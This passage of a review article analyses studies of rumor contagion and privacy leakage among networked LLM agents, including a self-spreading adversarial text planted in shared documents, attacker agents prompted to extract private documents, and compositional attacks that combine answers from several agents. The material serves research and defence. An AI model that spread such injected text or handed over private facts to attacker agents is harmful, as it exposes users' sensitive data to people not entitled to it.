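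Baumann and Starnini's numbers shouldn't be applied directly to Moltbook. They come from one small model, mistral:7b, and one prompt, which gives the agent a reason to share and treats sharing as support. Telling the agent to share only what it has checked might produce a very different f. The agents had no memory and never saw what their contacts wrote or who those contacts were. The networks also had little clustering, and repeated exposure should matter most in tightly knit groups. The method may well transfer, but someone would have to measure f again for each kind of agent and content.

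### Models fitted to the agents' own messages

Agents in a task team don't usually get a count of how many others believe something. They read one another's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false statement moves through such a team. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or relies on it, and merely mentioning it in order to reject it doesn't count. The network is directed: a(i,j) is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. If s(i,t) is the probability that agent i holds the statement in round t, then:

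s(i,t+1) = (1 − δ) s(i,t) + [1 − s(i,t)] × [1 − Π(1 − β a(i,j) s(j,t))]

The first term covers agents that already held the statement and didn't drop it, where δ is the probability of dropping it through forgetting or correction. The second term covers new adoptions. β is the probability that a message from an agent holding the statement leads its reader to adopt it, and the product Π runs over all agents that i reads. If an agent reads two others, each holding the statement with probability 0.5, and β is 0.6, each fails to pass it on with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Both fail with probability 0.49, so the agent adopts the statement with probability 0.51.

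Xie and colleagues derive this model from the independent cascade model, but their adopters try to spread the statement every round instead of once, and an agent that drops the statement can adopt it again. This makes the model closer to SIS, the epidemic model without immunity.

While few agents hold the statement, the equation simplifies to a linear one, and adoption grows if βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius ρ(A), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of links, measures how strongly the network feeds a signal back into itself. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four others.

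To test the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents' outputs contained it in each of five rounds. They repeated this 20 times per network and chose β and δ to fit the average curve. The table includes βρ(A), calculated from their fitted values, and the typical gap between the predicted and observed shares of agents with the codeword.

| Network of five agents | β | δ | βρ(A) | Typical error, percentage points |
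|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub exchanging messages with four others | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 3 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 3 |
| All read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 4 |

The fit is close, but the test isn't demanding. The model took its starting value from the first observed round, so its two adjustable numbers had to match only four points on each curve. It also gave every agent that same starting value, which discards the information about who had the codeword first. A codeword has no content to believe or doubt, so the experiment measures copying, and is arguably a better model of agents relaying a secret than of agents spreading a rumor. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of actual false instructions in six agent frameworks, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

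The chain also shows that the growth criterion can miss spread. No message in a one-way chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is 0 and the criterion isn't met, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents on average. The criterion detects amplification through loops, but a claim can pass down a line of agents without any loops.

β changes too much from one network to another to be a fixed property of the agents. It was 0.92 where each agent read at most one other and 0.37 where each read four. This may partly reflect the crude fit, but it is in line with Baumann and Starnini's finding that an agent's response to one sharer depends on how many contacts it has. The agents' roles seem to matter as well. In two frameworks built around a hub, a false statement introduced at the hub reached every agent, as the model would lead one to expect. Introduced at an ordinary worker, it produced infection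 rates of only 10% and 16%. With β at 0.67 in both directions and no forgetting, the worker's statement should soon have reached the hub and then everyone else. A single β for all links can't reproduce such a gap.

Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, found that differences between agents could be reduced to two groups. They connected 128 GPT-3.5 agents, each with five contacts, and seeded the network with news of protests or attacks in the Philippines. Each agent's prompt gave it one of 32 personality profiles, made by setting five traits to high or low. Agents with profiles in one group shared news about 5% of the time when asked, and those in the other group about 82%. Of the five traits, openness to new experiences made the biggest difference.

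Their simplest model is SI, or SIR without recovery, with a separate rate for each group. Let U₁ and U₂ be the shares of the population that belong to each group and haven't yet shared, and let E be the share that has. With k contacts per agent, the equations are:

dU₁/dt = −kτ₁U₁E

dU₂/dt = −kτ₂U₂E

The fitted rates are τ₁ = 0.013 and τ₂ = 0.285. With these rates, the simple model was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.1 for a 33-parameter model based on individual decisions. The comparison gives the simple model an advantage, because Tian and colleagues fitted it directly to the curve it had to match.

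The equations predict that everyone eventually shares the news, but the observed curve flattened between 80% and 90%. At the fitted rate, half of the reluctant agents would still not be sharing after about 11 rounds, even if all the other agents already were. The experiment lasted 15 rounds, which is too short to distinguish slow agents from agents that would never share. It also didn't test the effect of hubs or of agents that stop sharing, because every agent had five contacts and sharing was permanent.

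### The trade-off in adding links

If βρ(A) governs early growth, removing links should limit the spread of errors, but agents also rely on those links for accuracy. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask whether a network can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to contain errors. Their model, SEICS, distinguishes agents that have only received a false claim, agents that pass it on, and agents that have explicitly rejected it. Agents that reject the claim can later become susceptible again.

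Let a be the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and e the average number of exposures one adopter causes over each link before correction. If every agent has k contacts, one adopter leads to a × e × k others, and containment requires this number to stay below 1. Niu and colleagues also set a target for accuracy, assuming that each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of its contacts. In their example, a single agent's answer is right 65% of the time and the target is 90%, so each agent in a team of 32 needs at least 16 contacts. With e = 0.12 and a = 1/3, containment requires fewer than 25 contacts, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. With a = 2/3, containment allows at most 12, so no network meets both.

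This depends on how communication scales with the number of contacts. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, adding links weakens each one, and the number of early adoptions per spreader no longer depends on k. An agent that posts once for five hundred readers doesn't divide its communication among them, so the version with a fixed exposure per link probably suits a forum better. The accuracy requirement is likely too optimistic, because it assumes that agents make independent errors even if they share a language model.

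Niu and colleagues also ran six grok-4.3 agents on 36 invented tasks. As the number of contacts rose from 2 to 4 to 5, the average number of neighbors that adopted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67, or a third of exposed neighbors each time. That constant third came from the task. The prompt gave the false report a reliability of 0.80 and gave two of the six agents less reliable information of their own, and the agents followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions. The result therefore doesn't support a constant chance of adoption per contact or contradict Baumann and Starnini. The test confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it doesn't measure how convincing agents would find an ordinary rumor.

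### Who passed it to whom

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces each transmission in 12 simulated outbreaks, one for each combination of four language models and three settings. In each setting, 30 assistants worked for different people and could affect one another only through documents those people exchanged. The researchers planted adversarial text in three documents and attributed each later infection to the last infected source the assistant had read. Because they had optimised the text to spread, the infection rates are weak evidence about ordinary rumors, but the pattern of transmission is of more general interest.

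The table gives the reproduction number for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, when most others were still uninfected. The dispersion parameter D is small when a few assistants cause most of the infections. The generation interval is the median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused.

| Language model | Early reproduction number | Dispersion D | Generation interval, steps |
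|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | Over 1,000 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 10 |
| All four | 1.66 | 0.79 | 10 |

Every reproduction number is above 1, but each is estimated from only 19 to 30 early infections. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's reproduction number would be about 1.4. The generation interval mostly reflects how often the schedule gave assistants something to do.

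Among assistants infected by step 30, 43% passed the text to nobody, and the 20% that spread it most caused 62% of transmissions. Among all infected assistants, the figures are 53% and 69%, but some of these were infected too late to pass it on. The overall D of 0.79 is somewhat above the usual estimates for SARS and COVID-19 (about 0.1 to 0.6). Superspreading wasn't universal, since no Luna assistant infected more than three others.

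The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Among assistants with at least five turns, the well-connected ones were about as likely to become infected as the others (93% versus 92%), but they tended to encounter the text earlier. Of the infected assistants that hadn't started with a planted document, 90% had read no other document known to be infected before the one that infected them. This is consistent with simple contagion, whereas Baumann and Starnini's agents often shared only after several contacts had. The difference might come from the content, the language models or the fact that a document, unlike a count of supporters, includes the full text.

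Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, whereas the standard epidemic model starts with exponential growth. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to the limited rate at which assistants encountered infected documents and to the shrinking number of uninfected assistants. The population was also so small that linear growth would be hard to distinguish from brief exponential growth that levels off. With a reproduction number of 1.66 and ten steps per generation, infections would double about every 14 steps, and the three initial infections could double only about three times before reaching all 30 assistants.

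The classical models fit the documents less well. In those models a rumor ends when the last spreader stops spreading it, but among these assistants a file could restart it. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps, long after its author had finished with it. Another lineage stalled for 23 steps and then resumed when a new reader opened an old file.

### Agreement without averaging

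Another classical tradition treats opinions as numbers. In DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. Suppose A gives their own opinion 80% of the weight and B's 20%, while B gives their own 60% and A's 40%. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, they move to 0.8 and 0.4, then to 0.72 and 0.56, and converge on two thirds. A has twice B's influence on the outcome because B gives A twice as much weight as A gives B.

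Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested this by having 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. The prompts told each agent whether to start out for, against or neutral on the topic, and how much weight to give its own opinion. A separate language model scored every message, and Yazici and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

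The agents' opinions converged, but not to the value that DeGroot's model predicts. Their final scores had a standard deviation of only 0.083, while the model's typical error was 0.32 on a scale of length 1. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, about as often as random guesses. The topic affected the outcome more than the starting opinions did. Agents that began mostly in favor of bitcoin could still turn against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, agents drifted toward support. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the agents' opinions carry biases from the language model's training.

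Yet the same theory predicted the speed of agreement well. It predicts that disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. This gives about three rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 and between six and seven for 0.9. The measured times closely matched the formula, which had no parameters fitted to them. The network determined how fast the agents agreed in these experiments, but what they agreed on depended largely on the language model.

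This suggests that a false rumor about a familiar subject may spread or die out depending on the model's existing biases. But training gives a language model no bias about where Ruth will be on Tuesday, so there may be little to pull agents back from a false rumor about her clinic appointment.

### Which classical assumptions held

The assumption that topology shapes spread has the best support. In Yazici and colleagues' study, the connections between agents predicted how quickly they converged. In Baumann and Starnini's networks, hubs reduced the seed needed to reach the tipping point for most posts, as equations for human populations would suggest. But topology alone isn't enough to forecast spread. Xie and colleagues tested false instructions in two frameworks with the same hub layout, and the final infection rate was 42% in one and nearly 100% in the other.

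In the one experiment that measured adoption across many degrees, the assumption that each contact carries the same chance of adoption failed, and so did threshold rules based on a fixed fraction or a fixed number. A model can still work if it includes the measured response, so the mathematics of cascades seems sounder than the simple rules usually put into it. Treating all claims alike is also a mistake, because the outcome depended heavily on the post or the topic.

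Baumann and Starnini's agents all ran on the same language model, but each answer involved a separate random draw, and a theory that treats those draws as independent still worked. It is unclear whether the theory would also work if identical agents read and remembered the same long text, since their errors could then coincide much more often.

Daley and Kendall's assumption that spreaders stop when they meet others who already know the rumor remains untested in AI agents. Baumann and Starnini made sharing permanent, as did Tian and colleagues. Xie and colleagues let agents drop a claim, but not because it was no longer new. So there is no evidence yet that the classical result, in which 80% hear a rumor, applies to AI agents, or that they ever stop repeating something because it is old news.

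## Experiments in task teams: who ends up holding a secret

The agents had no reason to withhold the codeword that Xie and colleagues planted in their teams. To study leaks, researchers add a rule about who may know what. They give an agent some private facts, assign the team a task and then search the team's messages for those facts.

### What the final answer leaves out

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that included a patient's complete medical record when it asked a second agent to verify a booking. Its reply to the user was a harmless appointment confirmation, so anyone who checked only the reply would have missed the leak.

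To measure how often this happens, El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task gives the agents 29 private fields, and domain experts judged about three of them necessary. Passing on any of the others counts as a leak. The researchers distinguish seven channels for leaks: the final answer, messages between agents, the inputs agents send to tools, the outputs they get back, shared memory, system logs, and files the agents produce. They measured three of the seven in 4,979 runs with five language models. Every run had two versions, one with a single agent and one with a coordinator and a worker.

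| Channel | Runs with a leak, single agent | Runs with a leak, team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Does not exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Does not exist | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The team's final answers leaked less than the single agent's, perhaps only because the team worked from more structured prompts. But in 41.7% of runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak while the final answer was clean. Since 68.9% of runs leaked anything at all, an audit of final answers would miss about 61% of the runs with leaks (41.7/68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues give the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that is a share of all runs.

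However, El Yagoubi and colleagues use "leak" in a strict sense. They mostly measure whether agents share more than a task needs, which they distinguish from whether data reaches someone unauthorised. Ruth might not mind if a helper working for her own agent could read her diagnosis, but she would mind if the helper belonged to an insurer. The benchmark would count both cases the same way.

The rates also depend on the choice of tasks. In a smaller set of tasks for testing defenses, with no attacker, 48% of final answers leaked but only 31% of internal channels did, which is the opposite order. In another small test without attackers, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the absence of attacks, but in their main results messages leaked slightly more often without an attack (69.3% of runs) than with the strongest kind (66.3%).

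Leak rates differed widely between language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of message exchanges, GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%, and Mistral Large in 47.5% and 96.2%. All five models leaked more to other agents than to the user. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, they sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

### How distance protects a secret

Topology can matter only when there are more than two agents. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Topology Matters*, connected four, five or six agents in six different patterns. One agent, the target, had a private document, such as an adoption certificate with the child's name and date of birth. It was instructed to cooperate but to "be cautious about sharing sensitive information". A second agent, the attacker, was instructed to collect every detail, which the prompt presented as being thorough.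 The model often refused when the prompt openly described an attack. The other agents simply cooperated.

Answering the team's shared question never required the private facts. For the adoption certificate, the question was what purpose a unique identifier serves on such a document. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read its neighbors' latest responses and wrote a new one. The leakage rate is the share of 104 private facts that Liu and colleagues could recover from the attacker's final response.

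With Llama-3.1-70B and four agents, this rate was 29.65% in a complete graph, where every agent reads every other agent, and 17.47% in a tree. Most of the difference seems to come from distance. The table shows results for six agents, first on a chain with the target at one end and then for every placement that Liu and colleagues tested across the six topologies.

| Links between target and attacker | Chain, target at one end | All placements |
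|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.80% | 22% to 31% |
| 2 | 13.46% | 7% to 16% |
| 3 | 6.41% | 4% to 6% |
| 4 | 3.53% | 2% to 5% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 1% |

An attacker directly connected to the target recovered roughly a quarter of the facts, regardless of the rest of the network. The complete graph leaks most on average because every attacker in it is directly connected to the target. Distance may also explain why a tree of five agents leaked only 6.84%, far less than a tree of four or six. To save money, Liu and colleagues tested a random third of the possible placements in trees. If they numbered the agents from the top down, as is usual, none of the placements they tested for five agents connected the attacker directly to the target.

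Each extra link in the chain cut leakage by about half. The independent cascade model with a single probability for every link would predict a steeper drop, from 22% at one link to about 5% at two. It therefore appears that the target usually withholds a fact, but once it has disclosed one, the next agent passes it on about half the time. This interpretation is rough because a distant attacker's questions also have to travel down the chain before the target can answer them.

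All positions in the complete graph are equivalent, so differences between them show how noisy these rates are. Three placements with six agents gave 22%, 26% and 28%. A five-point difference between two topologies could therefore easily be chance, but the fall from 22% to 1% along the chain is too large for that.

For GPT-4o, the ranking of topologies is mostly noise. Its average leak rates ranged from 1.17% to 5.13%, and one percentage point is only about one fact out of 104. A star with extra links around the rim leaked most with four agents, and the complete graph leaked most with five or six. With GPT-4o-mini and six agents, the tree leaked most. Distance still mattered for GPT-4o: when the target was at one end of the six-agent chain, the leak rate was 5.45% to an immediate neighbor and at most 0.64% to an attacker further along. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so the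 absolute rates may not hold for agents running on current models.

### Reach and incidence

A secret can spread without any agent seeking it. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) took 485 of the *AgentLeak* tasks, tracked one private fact in each and ran every task with six different teams. The smallest team was the original pair of agents, and the others added agents that had no permission to see the fact. All the teams ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives the results without any attack.

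| Team | Tasks in which an added agent received the fact |
|---|---|
| Original pair | 0% |
| Star, 7 agents | 35.3% |
| Fully connected, 4 agents | 45.6% |
| Fully connected, 7 agents | 44.1% |
| Fully connected, 10 agents | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy, 7 agents | 49.9% |

The share of tasks with a leak in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% for all six teams, even when Ogundoyin and Ikram added attackers. The attacks also had little effect on the figures in the table. The highest rate under attack was 52.2%, in the hierarchy.

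These two measures can diverge because incidence is how often a secret leaks at all, while reach is who has it afterwards. Suppose Ruth's agent mentions the oncology clinic to a booking agent in six tasks out of ten. If her manager's agent then joins the team and reads all its messages, the secret still leaks in six tasks out of ten, but now her manager can learn it. Someone who monitors only incidence would see no change. This is why Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter checks who is about to receive a fact as well as whether the fact is sensitive.

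The original pair scores zero by definition, since that team has no added agents. Including it makes the effect of topology look larger than it is, so the range from 35% to 50% among the bigger teams is more informative. The measure also ignores how many added agents receive the fact. It was the same for teams of four and ten fully connected agents, but a secret may well have reached many more added agents in the larger team.

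On a third measure, Ogundoyin and Ikram report that the fact reached some recipient without permission in 84% to 86% of tasks. Any such case should be a leak, yet they found leaks in only about 62% of tasks, so the two measures can't cover exactly the same events.

The basic effect also appeared with three other language models, but its size differed greatly. In the larger teams, added agents received the fact in 57% to 66% of tasks with GPT-5-mini, 21% to 24% with Llama-3.3-70B and 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. The choice of model mattered more than the choice among the larger teams. None of these models leaked clearly more in the hierarchy than in the other large teams, and trees, which are also hierarchies, were among the safest topologies in the attacker experiments by Liu and colleagues. There is therefore little basis for calling any one topology the most dangerous.

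### Why the framework matters so much

An agent framework is the software that runs a team. It controls whose turn it is and which text each agent reads. Two frameworks can implement the same diagram of agents and links but put very different text into the agents' contexts.

Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the topology experiment in the LangGraph framework, then repeated it in AutoGen with the same language model. In the hierarchy, added agents received the secret in 49.9% of tasks with LangGraph but 24.7% with AutoGen. To find out why, they split the runs by whether at least one added agent was a single link away from the secret or some other agent would have had to relay it.

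| Framework | An added agent is one link away | A relay is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| LangGraph | 55.9% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, agents send one another messages, so a fact travels further only if each agent along the way repeats it. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read. This difference probably explains most of the gap, although the two frameworks also schedule agents differently. It would also explain why distance gave so much protection in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, whose agents rewrote their responses every round. When a team has a shared record, an agent five links away from the secret on the diagram may be able to read it directly.

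In a larger comparison, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 tasks in eight frameworks, again with the same model and prompts. They counted how often the private fact appeared without authorisation across all channels. AutoGen had the highest rate at 43.4%, followed by LangChain (25.5%), LangGraph (23.7%) and CrewAI (21.0%). The other four, which included OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, were below 0.7%. The highest rate was about 150 times the lowest, though the bottom four were too close together to rank.

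It isn't clear what the low-leakage frameworks do differently. Each one coordinated its agents differently, for example through delegation, handoffs or group chat, and most leaks occurred in the inputs and outputs of tools. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents handled the secret better, because a framework may have given them fewer occasions to mention it. Agents also often got identifiers wrong, reproducing them correctly 87% of the time in AutoGen but only 26% in LangChain. A wrong account number doesn't reveal the real one, but the agent that receives it has no way to tell that it's wrong.

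AutoGen had the highest rate in this comparison, but fewer of its added agents received the secret than LangGraph's did. This could happen if AutoGen's agents mention a secret more often, but mostly to agents and tools already in the task.

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that messages leaked at similar rates in the four frameworks they tested, and concluded that frameworks hardly differ. Two of those four, LangChain and CrewAI, belong to the high-leakage group in the later comparison, which didn't include the other two. Their conclusion therefore seems to come from testing a narrow selection of frameworks.

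### Which secrets get out, and when

How often agents leak information also depends on its kind. With Llama-3.1-70B, Liu and colleagues found that dates, times and coordinates leaked most, followed by locations and contact details. Names seldom leaked, and Social Security and credit card numbers almost never did. Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar pattern in Gemini-3.7-Flash, which forwarded structured items such as phone numbers and salaries in at most 3.7% of cases, but confidential strategies in 27.6%, internal notes in 36.4% and criminal histories in 63.6%.

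Models seem to have learned to protect information that looks like a secret. They are less reliable when information is sensitive only because of what it means, as with Ruth's appointment, which is a time and the name of a clinic. Leaks are harder to spot when agents reword the information. El Yagoubi and colleagues classified 226 leaks and found that agents had paraphrased the private information in 184 of them, for example by writing that an account balance "exceeds $50,000".

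Most leaks happen early. In the experiments with an attacker, leakage rose steeply for two or three rounds and levelled off by the third or fourth. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed agents for up to 20 turns and recorded 311 first disclosures in messages, answers, logs and files, 188 of them between the first turn and the third.

A secret that has survived the first few rounds may still leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted the turns after the opening task. When a turn asked an agent to confirm a detail, the agent disclosed the secret 26% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other type of turn. Leaks may therefore depend more on when somebody asks than on how long the agents have been talking. They might also depend on whether other agents are disclosing things, which researchers have tested on simulated platforms. A plateau within one short task is also weak evidence about agents with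 persistent memory, which can bring up a saved fact weeks later.

### Can agents piece a secret together?

In all of these experiments, at least one agent had the secret from the start. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies secrets that no single agent has. In one example, the first agent can look up customers' names, the second their purchases and the third their insurance claims. Each answer is harmless by itself, but someone who combines them can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he may be worried about his heart.

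Patil and colleagues call this compositional leakage. They built 119 scenarios in which an attacker could work out a secret only by combining answers from several agents. When the agents reasoned step by step but had no list of dangerous combinations, the attacker worked out no part of the secret in 31% of cases against Qwen3-32B, 34% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% against GPT-5.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for private facts that could be reconstructed from the logs of their task teams, and confirmed no cases. They checked whether a reader could infer the private fact from one channel that didn't state it, from two such channels together, or from what two agents had seen between them. Across 179,098 checks, a language model flagged 550 possible reconstructions, and a manual audit rejected all of them. There was no evidence of the true value in 443 of the 503 flagged pairs of agents,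 and in the other 60 one agent already had it word for word.

The two designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Patil and colleagues | Ogundoyin and Ikram |
|---|---|---|
| The secret at the start | In pieces, which are certain to fit together | Whole, in the hands of at least one agent |
| Who combines the pieces | An attacker that questions the agents | A language model that reads the logs afterwards |
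| Help with combining them | A correct plan of what to ask and whom | None |
| Number of sources | As many as the plan needs | One or two at a time |
| Result | At least partial success in 30% to 69% of cases | No confirmed case |

These results are compatible. Patil and colleagues show that agents will give the pieces of a secret to someone who knows what to ask for, and they describe their setup as an approximate upper bound. Ogundoyin and Ikram show that the pieces rarely come together by accident during ordinary work.

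The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem, because all 179,098 checks come from the same 485 tasks and aren't independent. If we treat each task as a single observation, finding no cases in 485 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. The audit covered only the flagged cases, so it could remove false alarms but not find reconstructions that the language model had missed. Also, many of the tracked facts were identifiers or account numbers, which nobody could deduce from harmless remarks.

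The risk is probably greatest where an organisation deliberately divides its data among different departments' agents, as in the example about John. An attacker there would have to come up with its own plan, and neither study measures how much harder that would make the attack.

### Sharing some facts and withholding others

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on both sharing and withholding information, because an agent that never told anyone anything would leak nothing but be useless to its team. Its 160 workplace scenarios involve three to five agents that can address the whole group or send private messages. Each agent has some facts it may tell everyone, some it may share only in private and some it must keep to itself. In one scenario, agents for a manager, human resources and finance plan layoffs, and the human resources agent has to help the others without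 revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

The score has four parts: whether agents share what they should, whether they ask the right colleague for what they lack, how quickly they obtain it, and whether they avoid serious privacy violations. YS and colleagues combine the parts with a geometric mean, so one bad result lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. An agent with 0.9 on three parts and 0.1 on the fourth would get 0.52 instead of 0.7.

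GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the six models, at 62%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 15% and had a serious violation rate of 9.9%. A prompt based on tracking what the other agents know and believe reduced that rate to 2.7% and raised the overall score to 40%, so in this case better privacy didn't reduce teamwork. All the models were poor at seeking information they needed, and they tended to exchange most of what they knew within four rounds or not at all.

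*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a stronger reason to reveal private information. In its 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents, the private facts are what the other agents need to know to reach a deal. In a negotiation about renewable energy, for example, one agent represented a commissioner who needed a quick agreement because of a large project that was still secret. The agent told a utility company's agent that the project was coming.

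The table shows the share of private facts that agents revealed, fully or through hints, with and without an instruction about which facts to keep private.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

(The abstract of *MAGPIE* gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with the instruction, but 35.1% is the rate without it.) The instruction reduced leakage for every model, but most of the leakage remained. Most of what remained was hints. With the instruction, GPT-5 fully revealed 5% of the facts and hinted at another 20%. A negotiator can hardly avoid giving some hints, because insisting on a fast timetable suggests there is a deadline.

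The agents rarely reached a deal, despite how much they revealed. Without the instruction, GPT-4 agents all agreed on a proposal in 13.5% of negotiations and GPT-5 agents in 5.3%, while Claude and Llama agents never did. Juneja and colleagues also scored the last proposal on how many of the negotiation's requirements it met. These scores tended to rise with leakage, which they interpret as a trade-off between privacy and completing the task. But GPT-5 generally had the highest scores and leaked the least, so a more capable model may do better at both. GPT-5 also judged both leakage and success, which might have biased the results in its favor.

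*MAGPIE* also attaches a penalty to each private fact without specifying who may receive it, as *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, points out. If the commissioner would gladly have told one trusted partner about the project to get a deal, *MAGPIE* would still count that disclosure as a leak, even though it would be a proper flow under contextual integrity.

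## Experiments on simulated social platforms: does one leak cause another?

A negotiating agent may have to hint at a private fact to get a deal. An agent on a forum has no such need, so if it leaks one anyway, that may be because it has just read other agents' leaks. Suppose Ruth's agent reads a post in which another agent mentions its owner's knee operation, and then posts about Ruth's clinic appointment. If the first post prompted the second, this is a peer effect, a change in an agent's behavior caused by seeing other agents behave that way. This differs from a relay, in which Ruth's agent would repeat the fact about the knee operation instead of disclosing one about its own owner.

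### Twenty-five days on an invented forum

The main evidence comes from Priyanshu and colleagues' simulated forum, where each of 2,533 agents had an invented owner with about 97 private attributes. The agents ran on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. They could browse 124 communities, post, reply and keep notes in a memory file. About a fifth of the agents were active on any simulated day, and over 25 days they wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies.

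Another language model then compared each item with its author's profile and flagged any of ten kinds of private information. About 2,500 items (2.2%) leaked something, or roughly one per owner. Replies leaked 1.8% of the time, so posts must have leaked about twice as often. General identity was the most common category, with 1,496 items, followed by employment (921), scheduling (812) and mental health (767). Some leaks were probably mild, since a general identity leak may be only a name or an age. Because the model checked each item only against its author's own profile, it generally would not have counted an agent repeating another owner's secret as a leak.

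The cumulative number of leaks grew in a straight line, by about 100 a day, as it would if the leak rate were constant. If each leak were setting off more than one other, the line should curve upward. Priyanshu and colleagues point to the steady growth as a sign that the problem builds up over time, but a cumulative count can't fall, so its growth alone doesn't show this.

### How much one leak adds

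The evidence for a peer effect comes from comparing replies. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when the previous message in the thread had leaked, and 1.6% of the time after a clean reply. Priyanshu and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase. Compared with the overall rate of 1.8%, the increase is 7.1-fold.

An eightfold increase from such a low base is not enough to keep leaks going. To see this, treat a thread as a chain in which the chance that a reply leaks depends only on whether the previous one did. In the long run, the share p of leaking replies must satisfy:

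p = 0.128p + 0.016(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.872), or 1.8%, the same as the observed rate. The match only weakly supports the chain model, because leaks are so rare that almost any version of the model would give a number slightly above 1.6%. A more useful result is that a leak raises the chance that the next reply leaks from 0.016 to 0.128, so each leak directly adds about 0.11 more leaks on average. In epidemic terms, this is a reproduction number of 0.11, far below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining spread.

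Those successors can cause further leaks, but the whole chain adds up to only 1 / (1 − 0.112) = 1.13 leaks, including the first. The peer effect would then account for about 160 of the roughly 1,460 leaking replies in the simulation, and the other 1,300 would have occurred anyway.

In this calculation, each leak can influence only one later message, but on a forum many agents may read a leak and then write something. If the leak affected each of them as strongly as it affects the next replier, it would need about nine such readers to cause one more leak on average (1/0.112 = 8.9). The simulated forum averaged 2.7 replies per post, so even a leaking post that influenced every reply below it would add only about 0.3 leaks.

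A feed ranked by popularity could change this. Suppose one leak in a hundred reaches the top of the feed and influences a thousand later messages, while each of the others influences one. Each leak then influences 11 messages on average and the reproduction number is 1.2, so leaks could sustain themselves even though nearly every chain would still die out quickly. But nobody has measured whether reading a leak affects what an agent posts elsewhere an hour later, so it may take far more than nine readers per leak to keep leaks spreading.

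### Peers or topics?

The calculations so far assume that peers cause the entire gap between 12.8% and 1.6%. The open simulation can't establish that, because nobody assigned the leaks at random. Some conversations prompt more disclosure than others. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in communities about memory and agent tools to over 16% in the introductions community, where agents are supposed to say who they are and whom they work for. A reply there is more likely to follow a leak and more likely to contain one, even if its author ignored the previous message.

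A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 3.5% of replies are in a community that leaks at 16%, the rest leak at 1.3%, and no agent influences any other. The overall rate is still 1.8%. The probability that a leak follows a leak is the average of the squared rates divided by the average rate:

(0.035 × 0.16² + 0.965 × 0.013²) / 0.018 = 0.058

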